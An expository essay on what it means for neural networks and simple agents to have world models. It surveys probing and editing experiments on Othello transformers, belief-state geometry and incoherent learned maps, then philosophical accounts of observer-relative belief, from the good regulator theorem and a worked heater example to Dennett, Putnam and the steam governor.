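A world model is **emergent** if a simple function can read it from the network's activity but no equally simple function can read it from the output. If researchers train a network to report the sentiment of a text, its activity will, as expected, contain the sentiment just before the report. This sentiment is not emergent, because it can be read just as simply from the output.

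A model M is **causal** if it affects the network's output. In the strongest case, M determines the output, so a function of M alone could replace the second half of the network. Li and colleagues think this is too much to expect of a large language model. Their weaker condition requires only that M determine some aspect of the output, and that this aspect vary from case to case. To show why a causal condition is needed, they describe a network whose activity has two parts. One part contains a world model, but the rest of the network uses only the other part.

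### The lookup table and the sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues examine a network's internal activity because they don't think perfect performance is enough to show that it has a world model. A program could correctly predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

Requiring a linear probe doesn't exclude the lookup table. Suppose the program has a separate switch for each row and turns on the one that matches the moves so far. A weighted sum can assign any board to any switch, so a linear probe with enough weights could recover every position. But it could do this equally well with the rows shuffled. It would also fail on any sequence missing from its training data, because it would have no useful weight for that switch. Testing the probe on new sequences, or comparing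 the program with a randomly scrambled one, would reveal the problem. The model also isn't emergent, because the program outputs the board itself.

Their example of a network that does better is one that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activity of a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here the world is the reviewers and their feelings, the data is the text, and the probe reads one neuron. If "simple" means reading a single number, this model is learned, since no single character of a review reveals its overall sentiment. It is also emergent, because the next character doesn't reveal it either. The model is causal, because the network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. But it isn't complete, because a reviewer's mood doesn't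 determine the next character.

These criteria are deliberately modest. Mitchell describes a scale of models by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, illustrated with the solar system. The lowest level is a table of stored answers. The next is a map, which shows where the planets are, followed by an orrery, a mechanical model that also shows how they move. The highest is a simulator, which can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. Li and colleagues say their definition captures the map. A network could meet all their conditions without meeting the Shanghai definition, which requires a model to predict the effects of actions.

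### Othello

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between two of their own. A captured disc changes colour, so one move can change several distant squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as E3 followed by D3, with no description of the rules or the board.

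The trained network chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. The researchers also trained a network on a set of games that excluded any beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This network chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time in games that began with the excluded move, so it can't have succeeded by memorising whole games.

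They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%. A probe that was itself a small neural network had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that an untrained transformer almost surely keeps all the information about the moves. Since the moves determine the board, mutual information with the board is already at its maximum before training. Training made that information easier for a probe to extract.

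A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network predicts moves for both players, and its activity encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for a linear probe of the colours. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game was right 62% of the time.

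Suppose one number in the network is +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and another is +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc is black if the two numbers have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two numbers gets the colour right in all four cases, although each number is easy to read. So a failed linear probe may mean only that the researcher has chosen the wrong variable.

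A reader of Mitchell's essay asked why this evidence should count against the view that the network has learned only statistics. The moves determine the board, so anything that depends on the moves will correlate with it. Comparing the network with an untrained one partly answers the question, but a better answer comes from changing the network's activity to match a different board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, the researchers paused the network, adjusted its activity until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, and let it continue. If the network uses this activity to choose moves, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The researchers counted the legal moves it left out and the illegal ones it included. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer.

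| Change to the board | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, possible position (2022) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, impossible position (2022) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding numbers (2023) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding numbers (2023) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The edits worked even for positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and that the network had therefore never met in training.

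By the 2025 criteria, the network's model of who owns each disc is learned, because ownership isn't a linear function of the moves. Its model of which squares are empty is not learned, because a weighted sum of the moves can detect whether anyone has played on a square. The board model is also emergent, since many different boards allow the same legal moves. It is causal too, but it doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the right moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. This gets more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. Editing the network's internal board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and a shortcut.

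*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the result to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features. This makes it less likely that the original finding was an accident of one network, but similar features are still only evidence about what a network's activity contains.

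### Belief-state geometry

The moves in Othello fully determine the board, but most histories leave some uncertainty about the world. An ideal observer would therefore assign a probability to each possible state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for these probabilities in small transformers they had trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

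One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps: produce a 0, produce a 1, then produce either at random. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know which step comes next, so before seeing any symbols, they give each step a probability of one third. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random step is next. After 1 and then 0, the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In all three cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the probability that the symbol after that is a 0 is 1/2 before any symbols are seen, 1 after "01" and 1/4 after "10". A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next symbol could treat the three cases as the same, but predicting the whole future requires distinguishing them.

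In general, let η be a row of probabilities for the hidden states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table giving the probability of producing symbol x and moving from each state to each other state. After the observer sees x, the new probabilities are

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

If there are three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded 64 numbers from the last layer of a trained transformer and used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's probabilities from them. The predicted points formed the same fractal. It appeared gradually during training and remained when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the probabilities among the input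 sequences, the fractal collapsed to a point, so regression would not have produced it from just any set of numbers.

A second process tests whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. The process produces two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. An ideal observer has 36 possible sets of probabilities, many of which predict the same next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between these sets (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than they matched differences in the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The probabilities were readable from all the layers together but not from the last layer alone, which makes sense because the last layer is used only to predict the next symbol.

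The network's activity therefore comes close to one of the stronger statistical conditions, since it keeps distinctions that matter for predicting the whole future. But these tests show only what a linear function can read from the network, not what the network does with it. Later work has looked at the mechanism. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes the shapes to a restricted form of belief updating that the transformer's attention mechanism carries out. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies interacting agents, adds an experiment that patches beliefs into the network, following earlier experiments that replaced activity to test what it causes. It also describes a 2026 study of transformers trained on restricted random walks. These transformers first summarise the history, then turn the summary into a prediction,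 and variants of the task share the same summary.

The ambiguity that Baltieri and colleagues point out also remains. If a decoded belief belongs to a model of one agent and its environment together, it may cause the network to make errors when someone uses the network in a new way.

### Accurate predictions from incoherent maps

Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for that kind of failure in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They tested what networks predict, without examining their internal activity, and argued that the usual test, whether the predicted next move is legal, is too easy. In Connect Four, for example, a player can drop a disc into any column that holds fewer than six. A program that ignored all earlier moves and picked columns at random would make only legal moves for at least the first six turns.

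Their two tests, which don't require a probe, use a principle from formal language theory: two sequences lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. A network that has recovered the states should therefore accept the same continuations after two sequences if they lead to the same state, and different continuations if they don't.

Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always chose possible turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those choices, it included streets that couldn't exist, some of them crossing over others. The networks also performed worse when the researchers forced detours. Those trained on random journeys handled detours better than those trained on efficient ones, which makes sense, because efficient drivers rarely show what happens after a wrong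 turn.

In a 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues tested what networks learn easily from new data. If a network has learned the structure behind its training data, a little further training on a related task should lead it to general rules that respect that structure. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. Its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. When the researchers fitted formulas to these predictions, they got different and physically meaningless laws for different samples. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

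These results are compatible with the board-editing experiments, because a network can contain a map of the current position that affects its moves and still fail to rely on it for a new task. But the results show that a readable and causal model may be narrower than the phrase "world model" suggests. Li and colleagues expect something similar in general-purpose systems, where they think researchers can hope to find at most a "local" world model that holds only for certain kinds of input.

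Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, offer a theoretical reason why accuracy doesn't guarantee a world model. Many different internal calculations fit the same data perfectly, so the data alone can't show which one a network will learn. They argue that a preference for simple solutions decides this. They represent everything as bits and measure a function's complexity by the largest number of bits it has to combine at once. For a single task, working out the world's hidden variables first is never simpler than solving the task directly. With many tasks, the network can reuse the same variables. If there are d hidden variables, learning them is certain to be the simpler solution once it reduces the total complexity of the tasks by more than d². With 10 hidden variables and a reduction of 3 per task, that takes 34 tasks. This gives some reason to expect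 world models in networks trained on varied data, but it assumes that training finds the simplest solution.

### Representation and belief

Philosophers have proposed standards that overlap with what these experiments test. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding argues that a pattern of activity represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

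Researchers can use a probe to test whether a network encodes some information. To test whether the network uses that information, they can erase it and check whether the network performs worse. A network may encode the same information in several ways, so removing the single direction that a probe has found doesn't test whether the network needs the information. A newly trained probe may find it elsewhere, which is the problem that gives *Refit the Probe* (2026) its title. To test for misrepresentation, researchers can change the network's activity so that it represents something false, and see whether the network behaves as if that were true.

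The edited Othello networks meet all three conditions fairly well. After an edit, a square in the real game holds one player's disc, but the network predicts moves that would be legal if the disc belonged to the other player. Mutual information stays the same when labels are swapped, but the experiment limits which labels fit. If the researchers had confused "mine" with "yours" during the edit, the predicted moves would not have matched the board they intended. The network's later layers act as a decoder, so the researchers don't have to choose one arbitrarily. But one could still describe the activity as representing something slightly different, such as which lines of discs a player could capture.

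Belief requires more than correlation, and Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for it in language models. Accuracy requires the model's internal states to be mostly right on subjects we would expect the model to know about. Coherence requires the states to fit together, so that the model doesn't treat both a statement and its negation as true. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects. Use requires the states to affect what the model does.

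In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the same two philosophers examined probes meant to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. The probes did well on statements like those in their training data but often failed when someone added the word "not". The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in one set of sentences, much as the skin-lesion network had detected rulers.

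Researchers can easily mistake a probe's coherence for the network's. A probe for an Othello square is designed to give "mine", "yours" and "empty" probabilities that add up to 1, whatever the network's activity. To show that the network itself is coherent, researchers would need evidence that its activity for different squares and moments fits together and affects its moves accordingly. Shai and colleagues' "belief states" are beliefs in the engineering sense of a probability distribution, and finding one in a network doesn't show that it meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

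### Two copies of the board

Suppose an engineer builds an Othello network that keeps two identical copies of the board in its activity, but its later layers use only the second. Both copies carry exactly the same information about the moves, the real board and the network's output. A probe can decode the board equally well from either copy, and control tasks will give both the same selectivity. If one copy is learned and emergent, so is the other, because those conditions compare each copy with the same input and output. Even the stronger statistical conditions, such as being the smallest summary that predicts the future, don't distinguish the two.

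Editing can distinguish the two copies. The network's moves stay the same if researchers change a disc in the first copy, but change if they edit the second. Correlation, however strong and easy to read, can't meet the condition that the network uses the state. Harding's test for misrepresentation also depends on this condition, because a false entry in the first copy would never lead the network to make a wrong move.

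## Is the model in the agent or in the observer's description?

Editing an Othello network can show which copy of the board its moves depend on, but the researchers still supply the labels "mine" and "yours". Some theorists think every model belongs partly to whoever describes it. On their view, an agent's internal states change in regular ways, which an observer may describe as updating beliefs. The description has to fit those changes, but if several descriptions fit, nothing inside the agent makes one of them the correct one.

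### Beliefs for a counter

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, made this view precise. They start with a machine that has a set of internal states and a rule for how each input changes its state. To interpret the machine, an observer needs a hypothesis about how some hidden world produces the inputs, and an interpretation map that assigns a belief to each internal state. Here a belief is a set of probabilities for the condition of the hidden world. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires whenever an input changes the machine's state.

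One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input. Suppose the inputs are readings of the coin in the earlier example, and let d be the number of heads readings minus the number of tails readings. An observer who assumes that each reading is right with probability q can take state d to mean that the odds on heads are

(q / (1 − q))ᵈ to 1.

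Another heads reading raises d by one and multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), as Bayes' rule requires. If q is 0.9, a difference of 3 means odds of 729 to 1. If q is 0.6, the same state means 3.4 to 1, and if q is 0.5, every state means even odds. All these interpretations are consistent. The real sensor is right 90% of the time, so only the first gives the true odds, but Virgo and colleagues deliberately leave the real world out of their definition to allow for a reasoner whose beliefs are consistent but wrong, perhaps because somebody has moved it to a new environment.

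Virgo and colleagues show that the consistency requirement rules out all but trivial interpretations of a machine with finitely many states, unless some inputs make some changes of state impossible. Taken strictly, this excludes almost any real memory chip, because heat has a tiny chance of flipping any of its bits. They expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, which would be easier for a real device to meet.

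### From regulation to belief

The 2025 theorem by Virgo and colleagues, which they offer as a replacement for Conant and Ashby's, uses a simpler kind of belief. It is the set of environment states that the agent considers possible, without probabilities.

The agent and its environment are two coupled machines, with the agent acting on the environment and receiving readings from it. Both are deterministic, so their current states together determine their next states.

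An observer first chooses a good set, which contains all the pairs that count as success. For a thermostat, these might be the pairs in which the room is at a comfortable temperature. For an animal, the good set might concern the animal's body temperature.

Whether an agent succeeds can depend on where it starts. The observer therefore looks for a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of good pairs, each of which leads to a pair in the set. If the agent and environment start inside this set, they never leave it. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

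The next step is to define consistent beliefs. Imagine a person who knows only that the environment is in one of the states in some set B. The person takes action a and gets reading s. They can then work out

update(B, a, s) = all the states that some state in B could have led to, given action a and reading s.

The person may also forget some of this by adding other possibilities back in. Let ψ be an interpretation map, so that ψ(m) is the belief that the observer assigns to internal state m. The map is consistent if, for every internal state m and every reading s,

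update(ψ(m), a, s) ⊆ ψ(m′),

where a is the action the agent takes in state m, m′ is the state it moves to, and ⊆ means "is contained in". If the belief had ruled out the reading s, the left-hand side is empty and the condition holds automatically.

The observer uses a second map, φ, to describe the agent's goal. The set φ(m) contains the environment states in which the goal is met when the agent is in state m. Judged by its own beliefs, the agent is a good regulator if every belief ψ(m) is contained in φ(m) and at least one belief is not empty. It then always believes that its goal is met.

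The theorem is that the two definitions of a good regulator are equivalent. To prove it, let ψ(m) be the set of environment states paired with m in the regulating set, and let φ(m) be the set of those paired with m in the good set. The beliefs are consistent exactly when each pair in the regulating set leads to a pair in that set. Some belief is non-empty exactly when the regulating set is non-empty. The agent believes that its goal is met exactly when every pair in the regulating set is good.

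The theorem covers every good regulator in the deterministic setting, including one that can see only part of its environment. But the proof is short because ψ and φ are just the regulating set and the good set in a different form, as Virgo and colleagues point out. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the agent contains an extra component that holds its beliefs.

### A heater with nine sets of beliefs

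Suppose that a room's temperature runs from 0 to 5, and that 1 to 4 is good. A heater raises the temperature by one step when it is on, and the room cools by one step when it is off, except that the temperature can't go beyond either end of the scale. The heater switches off after a reading of 3 or more and on after a reading of 2 or less. From each good temperature, the next step is as follows:

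| Temperature now | Next step if the heater is on | Next step if the heater is off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, on | 0, on (too cold) |
| 2 | 3, off | 1, on |
| 3 | 4, off | 2, on |
| 4 | 5, off (too hot) | 3, off |

If the heater is on at 2, the room goes to 3 and the heater switches off. The room then returns to 2 and the heater switches on again. The pairs (on, 2) and (off, 3) form the smallest regulating set. An observer who chooses this set will say that the heater is certain about the temperature and believes it is 2 when the heater is on and 3 when the heater is off.

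The largest regulating set contains every pair from which the room stays good forever. An observer who chooses this set will say that the heater believes the temperature is 1, 2 or 3 when it is on, and 2, 3 or 4 when it is off. On this interpretation, the heater learns the exact temperature from each reading and immediately forgets it, keeping only enough information to choose its next action.

Seven other regulating sets lie between these two, which makes nine permitted sets of beliefs for one heater with one goal. The wiring, the readings and the switching are the same in all nine cases.

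The choice of interpretation also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the heater is on and the room is at 1. The first observer says the heater wrongly believes the temperature is 2. The second says it correctly believes the temperature is 1, 2 or 3. But under all nine interpretations, the heater is mistaken if it is on when the room is at 4, because none of them includes 4 among the temperatures the heater considers possible when on.

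The observer has few maps to choose from. Of the 4,096 ways to assign a set of temperatures to each of the heater's two states, only nine meet the conditions. Suppose another observer swaps the first observer's labels, so that "on" means 3 and "off" means 2. From 3, the heater would raise the temperature to 4 and switch off, but under the swapped map, the heater now believes the temperature is 2. The swapped map is therefore inconsistent, even though swapping labels doesn't change the mutual information. The observer could make it consistent only by also changing the imagined environment, so that the heater cooled the room and the thermometer read backwards.

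Someone who measured correlation instead would also have to choose which pairs to include. Once the heater has settled into switching between the two pairs in the smallest regulating set, its state shares one bit of information with the temperature. If all six pairs in the largest set are equally likely, the heater's state shares only a third of a bit with the temperature.

### The doorstop and the detective

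The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has one internal state, one "action" and one "reading", but keeps a door open. Its environment may be complicated, with draughts and people coming and going, and so may the regulating set. According to the theorem, an observer can interpret the doorstop as believing that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. This belief can stay the same at the next step, because every state in the set leads to another one in the set.

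Virgo and colleagues accept that this result permits the interpretation, but they see no need to take it seriously. They call it trivial because the belief never depends on the doorstop's state. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The beliefs that the theorem assigns to the detective should reflect what the detective really knows, and they change as the investigation goes on. They call the detective highly "intertwined" with the environment, since what the detective does next depends on what has turned up so far.

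Virgo and colleagues use this to explain simple robots that seem to do their tasks without a model. On their account, such robots do have models, but these may be close to the doorstop's. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always build a model first when designing a regulator.

On the correlation view, a doorstop with only one state has no model, because it can't share information with anything. An agent that records every reading but lets the room freeze shares plenty of information with the room, but it has no regulating set, so the theorem gives no reason to say that it has beliefs according to which its goal is met.

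### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already argued that beliefs can depend on a point of view and still be real. An observer who takes what he called the "intentional stance" predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer could instead predict it from the laws of physics (the "physical stance") or from what its parts are designed to do (the "design stance").

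Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what he means by a real pattern using a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. But if the picture consists of evenly spaced black bars, apart from a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett says a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

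A pattern can be real even if it is very noisy. If each dot has a 1% chance of having the wrong colour, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits on average. If the chance is 25%, it takes about 730, which is still fewer than listing every dot would take. At 50%, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as listing every dot, so the bars are no longer a real pattern, even if the printer was meant to produce them.

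Dennett then imagines a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, the grid of on-off cells from Flint's example, which might need around ten trillion cells. Someone could predict its next move by calculating what every cell will do, or by assuming that it wants to win and looking for a good move. The second method is sometimes wrong but saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks beliefs are real because they belong to a pattern in behaviour that people can use in this way to make predictions. He disagrees with Fodor, who thinks beliefs are real only if the pattern also appears in the structures of the brain.

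Two observers can find different real patterns in the same person. Suppose both make good predictions, but one uses a simple account that is often wrong, while the other uses a complicated account that is wrong less often. They will sometimes disagree about what the person will do, and each will sometimes be right. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which account describes the person's real beliefs. The nine interpretations of the heater are a milder case, because they all predict the same switching.

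Dennett's test gives a reason to take the detective's beliefs more seriously than the heater's. "Off after 3 or more, on after 2 or less" already describes everything the heater does, so adding beliefs only makes the description longer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* similarly proposes that explaining behaviour by thoughts and wants is justified because it reveals patterns a chemical explanation would miss. An animal may climb, dig or press a lever. These movements have little in common physically, but the animal makes them all because it thinks they will get it food. The heater switches off by the same mechanism every time, so attributing a belief to it reveals no further pattern.

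This test measures only behaviour, so it can't settle every question about internal models. It can't distinguish between the two copies of the board in the Othello network, or between a program that looks up its moves in a table and one that works them out.

### Can anything be interpreted as anything?

If observers supply the interpretation, a rock might seem to have any model they choose. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1988, claiming that every ordinary physical system that is open to its surroundings carries out every computation of a certain simple kind.

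In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument. It compares an abstract machine that alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it. An observer can therefore define "A" as any of the physical states the rock was in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" as any of those it was in during the other three. Under these definitions, the rock has gone through ABABABA, just like the machine. The same method would work for any longer sequence, apparently including the steps of a detective's reasoning.

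Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping matches only what the rock happened to do. To carry out a computation, a system must also be one that would go from A to B under other conditions, and the same must be true of states it never enters. Putnam's rock might have behaved quite differently if a cloud had passed over.

This objection doesn't work against every version of the argument. Chalmers shows that any system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it meets his requirement for implementing any machine without inputs. Many simple objects contain something like both. He concludes that machines without inputs are too simple to be useful descriptions of a mind.

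If a machine records all its inputs, an observer can describe it as performing a calculation that it doesn't perform. Suppose one device always outputs zero, while another checks whether each input is a prime number but also always outputs zero. If the first device has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, an observer can match each record to the state the second device would be in after the same inputs. By this standard, the first device carries out the whole calculation, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

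Chalmers's solution is to describe a computation as having several parts that affect one another, and to require a separate physical part for each. A simple record no longer works, because every part would need to record the earlier states of all the others. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, too long for any real system to store. Chalmers would like to exclude even these impossible systems but admits that his definition doesn't.

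He accepts that one system can carry out several computations and that observers may describe whichever interests them. But whether a description is true doesn't depend on the observer.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. In this version, every open system goes through the same steps, over a limited time, as any given machine running a program. This matters if what a system actually does is all that counts. But a world model is supposed to help an agent deal with situations that may never arise, so what the agent would do has to matter too. The consistency condition on belief maps reflects this by covering every internal state and every reading, including those that never occur.

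A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, makes a related point about how much work the interpretation takes. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on could "carry out" any computation if an observer matched each number to one of its steps. But the observer would have to work out every step first, so the numbers would contribute nothing. By contrast, the map for the heater has two entries and remains correct however long the heater runs.

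So a system can't be interpreted in just any way, but there is always some interpretation that fits it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes an agent by a goal and the environment it supposedly believes it is in. The paper proves that any deterministic behaviour is the only best choice for some combination of the two. An observer can always say the agent believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. Finding a goal and a belief that explain something's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that it is an agent.

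Another example shows that the same behavior can be explained by a belief or by a goal. Suppose an agent needs to succeed at least once. On its first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters world X, or fails and enters world Y. It can't tell which has happened. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. B is always the best choice, because in X the agent has already succeeded. An observer could say that the agent acts as if it were certain of being in Y, or that it knows it is probably in X but doesn't care about a second success, and either description would fit everything the agent does.

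### The free energy principle

These theorists allow many interpretations, but Karl Friston's free energy principle seems to pick out one. It starts with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the inside tells them nothing more about the outside. The heater's blanket would consist of the sensor readings and the on-off signal. According to the principle, if a system with a Markov blanket persists in a steady way, its internal states appear to infer what is happening outside, because one can match each of them to a set of probabilities for the external states.

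McGregor and colleagues note that this work usually looks for a single privileged belief, tied to the environment where the system is actually or typically found. For the heater, the natural candidate is the first observer's interpretation, since in the long run the room is always at 2 when the heater is on and at 3 when it is off. But this choice brings back the correlation view, because the belief is then whatever usually accompanies the internal state. It also assumes that the system and its surroundings have settled into a steady pattern. Virgo and colleagues avoided that assumption in 2021 by separating the environment a reasoner believes in from the one it inhabits.

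*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) argues that writers on the free energy principle confuse two kinds of Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for simplifying calculations in a statistical model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and the world. Pearl blankets are well established but can't settle much in philosophy. Friston blankets could, but they need strong theoretical assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply. For example, an engineer can draw a blanket around a heater's controller, or around the controller and the room together, so being able to draw one doesn't show where the agent ends.

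Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcoming the distinction but objecting to making it so sharp. They think there is a continuum between treating a blanket as a useful tool and treating it as part of the world. This seems right about scientific practice, where a boundary that keeps proving useful may turn out to be real. But a claim that a particular system really makes inferences would still need evidence beyond being able to draw a blanket around it. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that there is no viable way to develop even the research programme that treats blankets as tools.

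### Putting the model back in the agent

Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the observer's role. One is to consider every possible choice of boundary, goal and regulating set instead of picking one. Another is to find a measure that ranks some choices above others. A third is to look for biological reasons to prefer certain goals, such as an organism's need to maintain itself.

The first suggestion works well for the heater once the goal is fixed. Under all nine interpretations, the heater considers 2 possible and rules out 4 when it is on, and considers 3 possible and rules out 1 when it is off. Its belief also changes when it switches under every interpretation. These are facts about the heater and its task that don't depend on which regulating set an observer prefers.

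The belief assigned to the doorstop, by contrast, never changes. An observer may assign the same belief to all of an agent's states only if the environment would remain consistent with that belief whichever action the agent took. If the goal concerns only the environment, we can test for triviality by asking whether the agent, from a suitable starting point, could choose among its actions at random and still succeed. The doorstop could, because it has only one action, but the heater could not, because a long enough run of "on" or "off" would make the room too hot or too cold. Every interpretation of the heater is therefore non-trivial in this sense.

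But this test isn't strict enough. Suppose we replace the heater's controller with a timer that alternates between on and off and ignores the thermometer. If the timer is on when the room is at 1, 2 or 3, the temperature goes up one step and then back down, and it stays good forever. The timer's largest regulating set is the same as the heater's. An observer who chooses this set must say that the timer believes the temperature is 1, 2 or 3 when on, and 2, 3 or 4 when off, although the timer never takes in any information about the room.

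The difference shows up if a draught cools the room from 3 to 1 just before an "off" step. The original controller lets the temperature fall to 0 once, then brings it back into the good range and keeps it there, whereas the timer leaves the room moving between 0 and 1 forever. So a measure of non-triviality should also account for how much the agent's success depends on its readings. One could estimate this by replacing the readings with random ones and seeing how much worse the agent does, much as Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble information to test whether a system needs it. The timer would do no worse, while the original controller would soon fail.

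A measure like this would make having a model a property of the agent in relation to a goal, but someone would still have to choose the goal. If an observer decides that every temperature from 0 to 5 is good, the heater can't fail, and a single unchanging belief is enough for both its states, which makes it as trivial as the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues suggest defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. That might suit an organism, but the heater will still exist whether the room is warm or cold.

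McGregor and colleagues don't yet have a way to tell which attributions are better. They suspect it depends on limits on memory and reasoning, which might exclude the far-fetched beliefs that fit any behaviour. For some goals, however, history may be enough to decide. If an engineer built the heater to keep the room between 1 and 4, that is true regardless of who is watching the heater now.

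## What is lost by refusing to speak of representations?

An engineer could explain everything the heater does from its wiring and the room's temperature, without mentioning beliefs. Some philosophers and scientists think we could likewise explain animals and people without mentioning representations. They accept that internal states correlate with the world and that these correlations help to explain behaviour. But they either deny that the states are about anything, or treat saying so as a convenience for whoever is explaining the behaviour.

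### Covariation without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take the first position for basic minds, which include the minds of insects and much of human perception and skilled movement. In their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*, they accept that covariation is everywhere in nature. The number of rings in a tree, for example, covaries with its age. But content requires a condition of truth or accuracy, and covariation doesn't supply one, since the rings are neither true nor false. Hutto and Myin call this gap between covariation and content the hard problem of content. They argue that nobody has closed it, and conclude that basic minds have no content. On their view, content begins with language and with shared practices in which people correct one another.

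Dretske would have agreed that bare information can't be false. The dispute is over what follows from this, because theories like Millikan's explain how a state can be wrong by what selection favoured it for doing. Hutto and Myin reply that selection can explain what an animal responds to, but not how the animal's state describes it. The long disagreement over whether the frog's state means "fly" or "food" gives this reply some force. But a state may not need an exact content to be plainly wrong, since the frog's state is wrong about an experimenter's hand under every candidate meaning.

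### The steam governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's governor to show how one might explain minds without representations. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed as its load varies. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

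Van Gelder compares this with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. Such a device would pass representations from one step to the next. Watt's governor has no separate steps. Its arms hang at an angle θ from the vertical, which changes according to

θ″ = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′.

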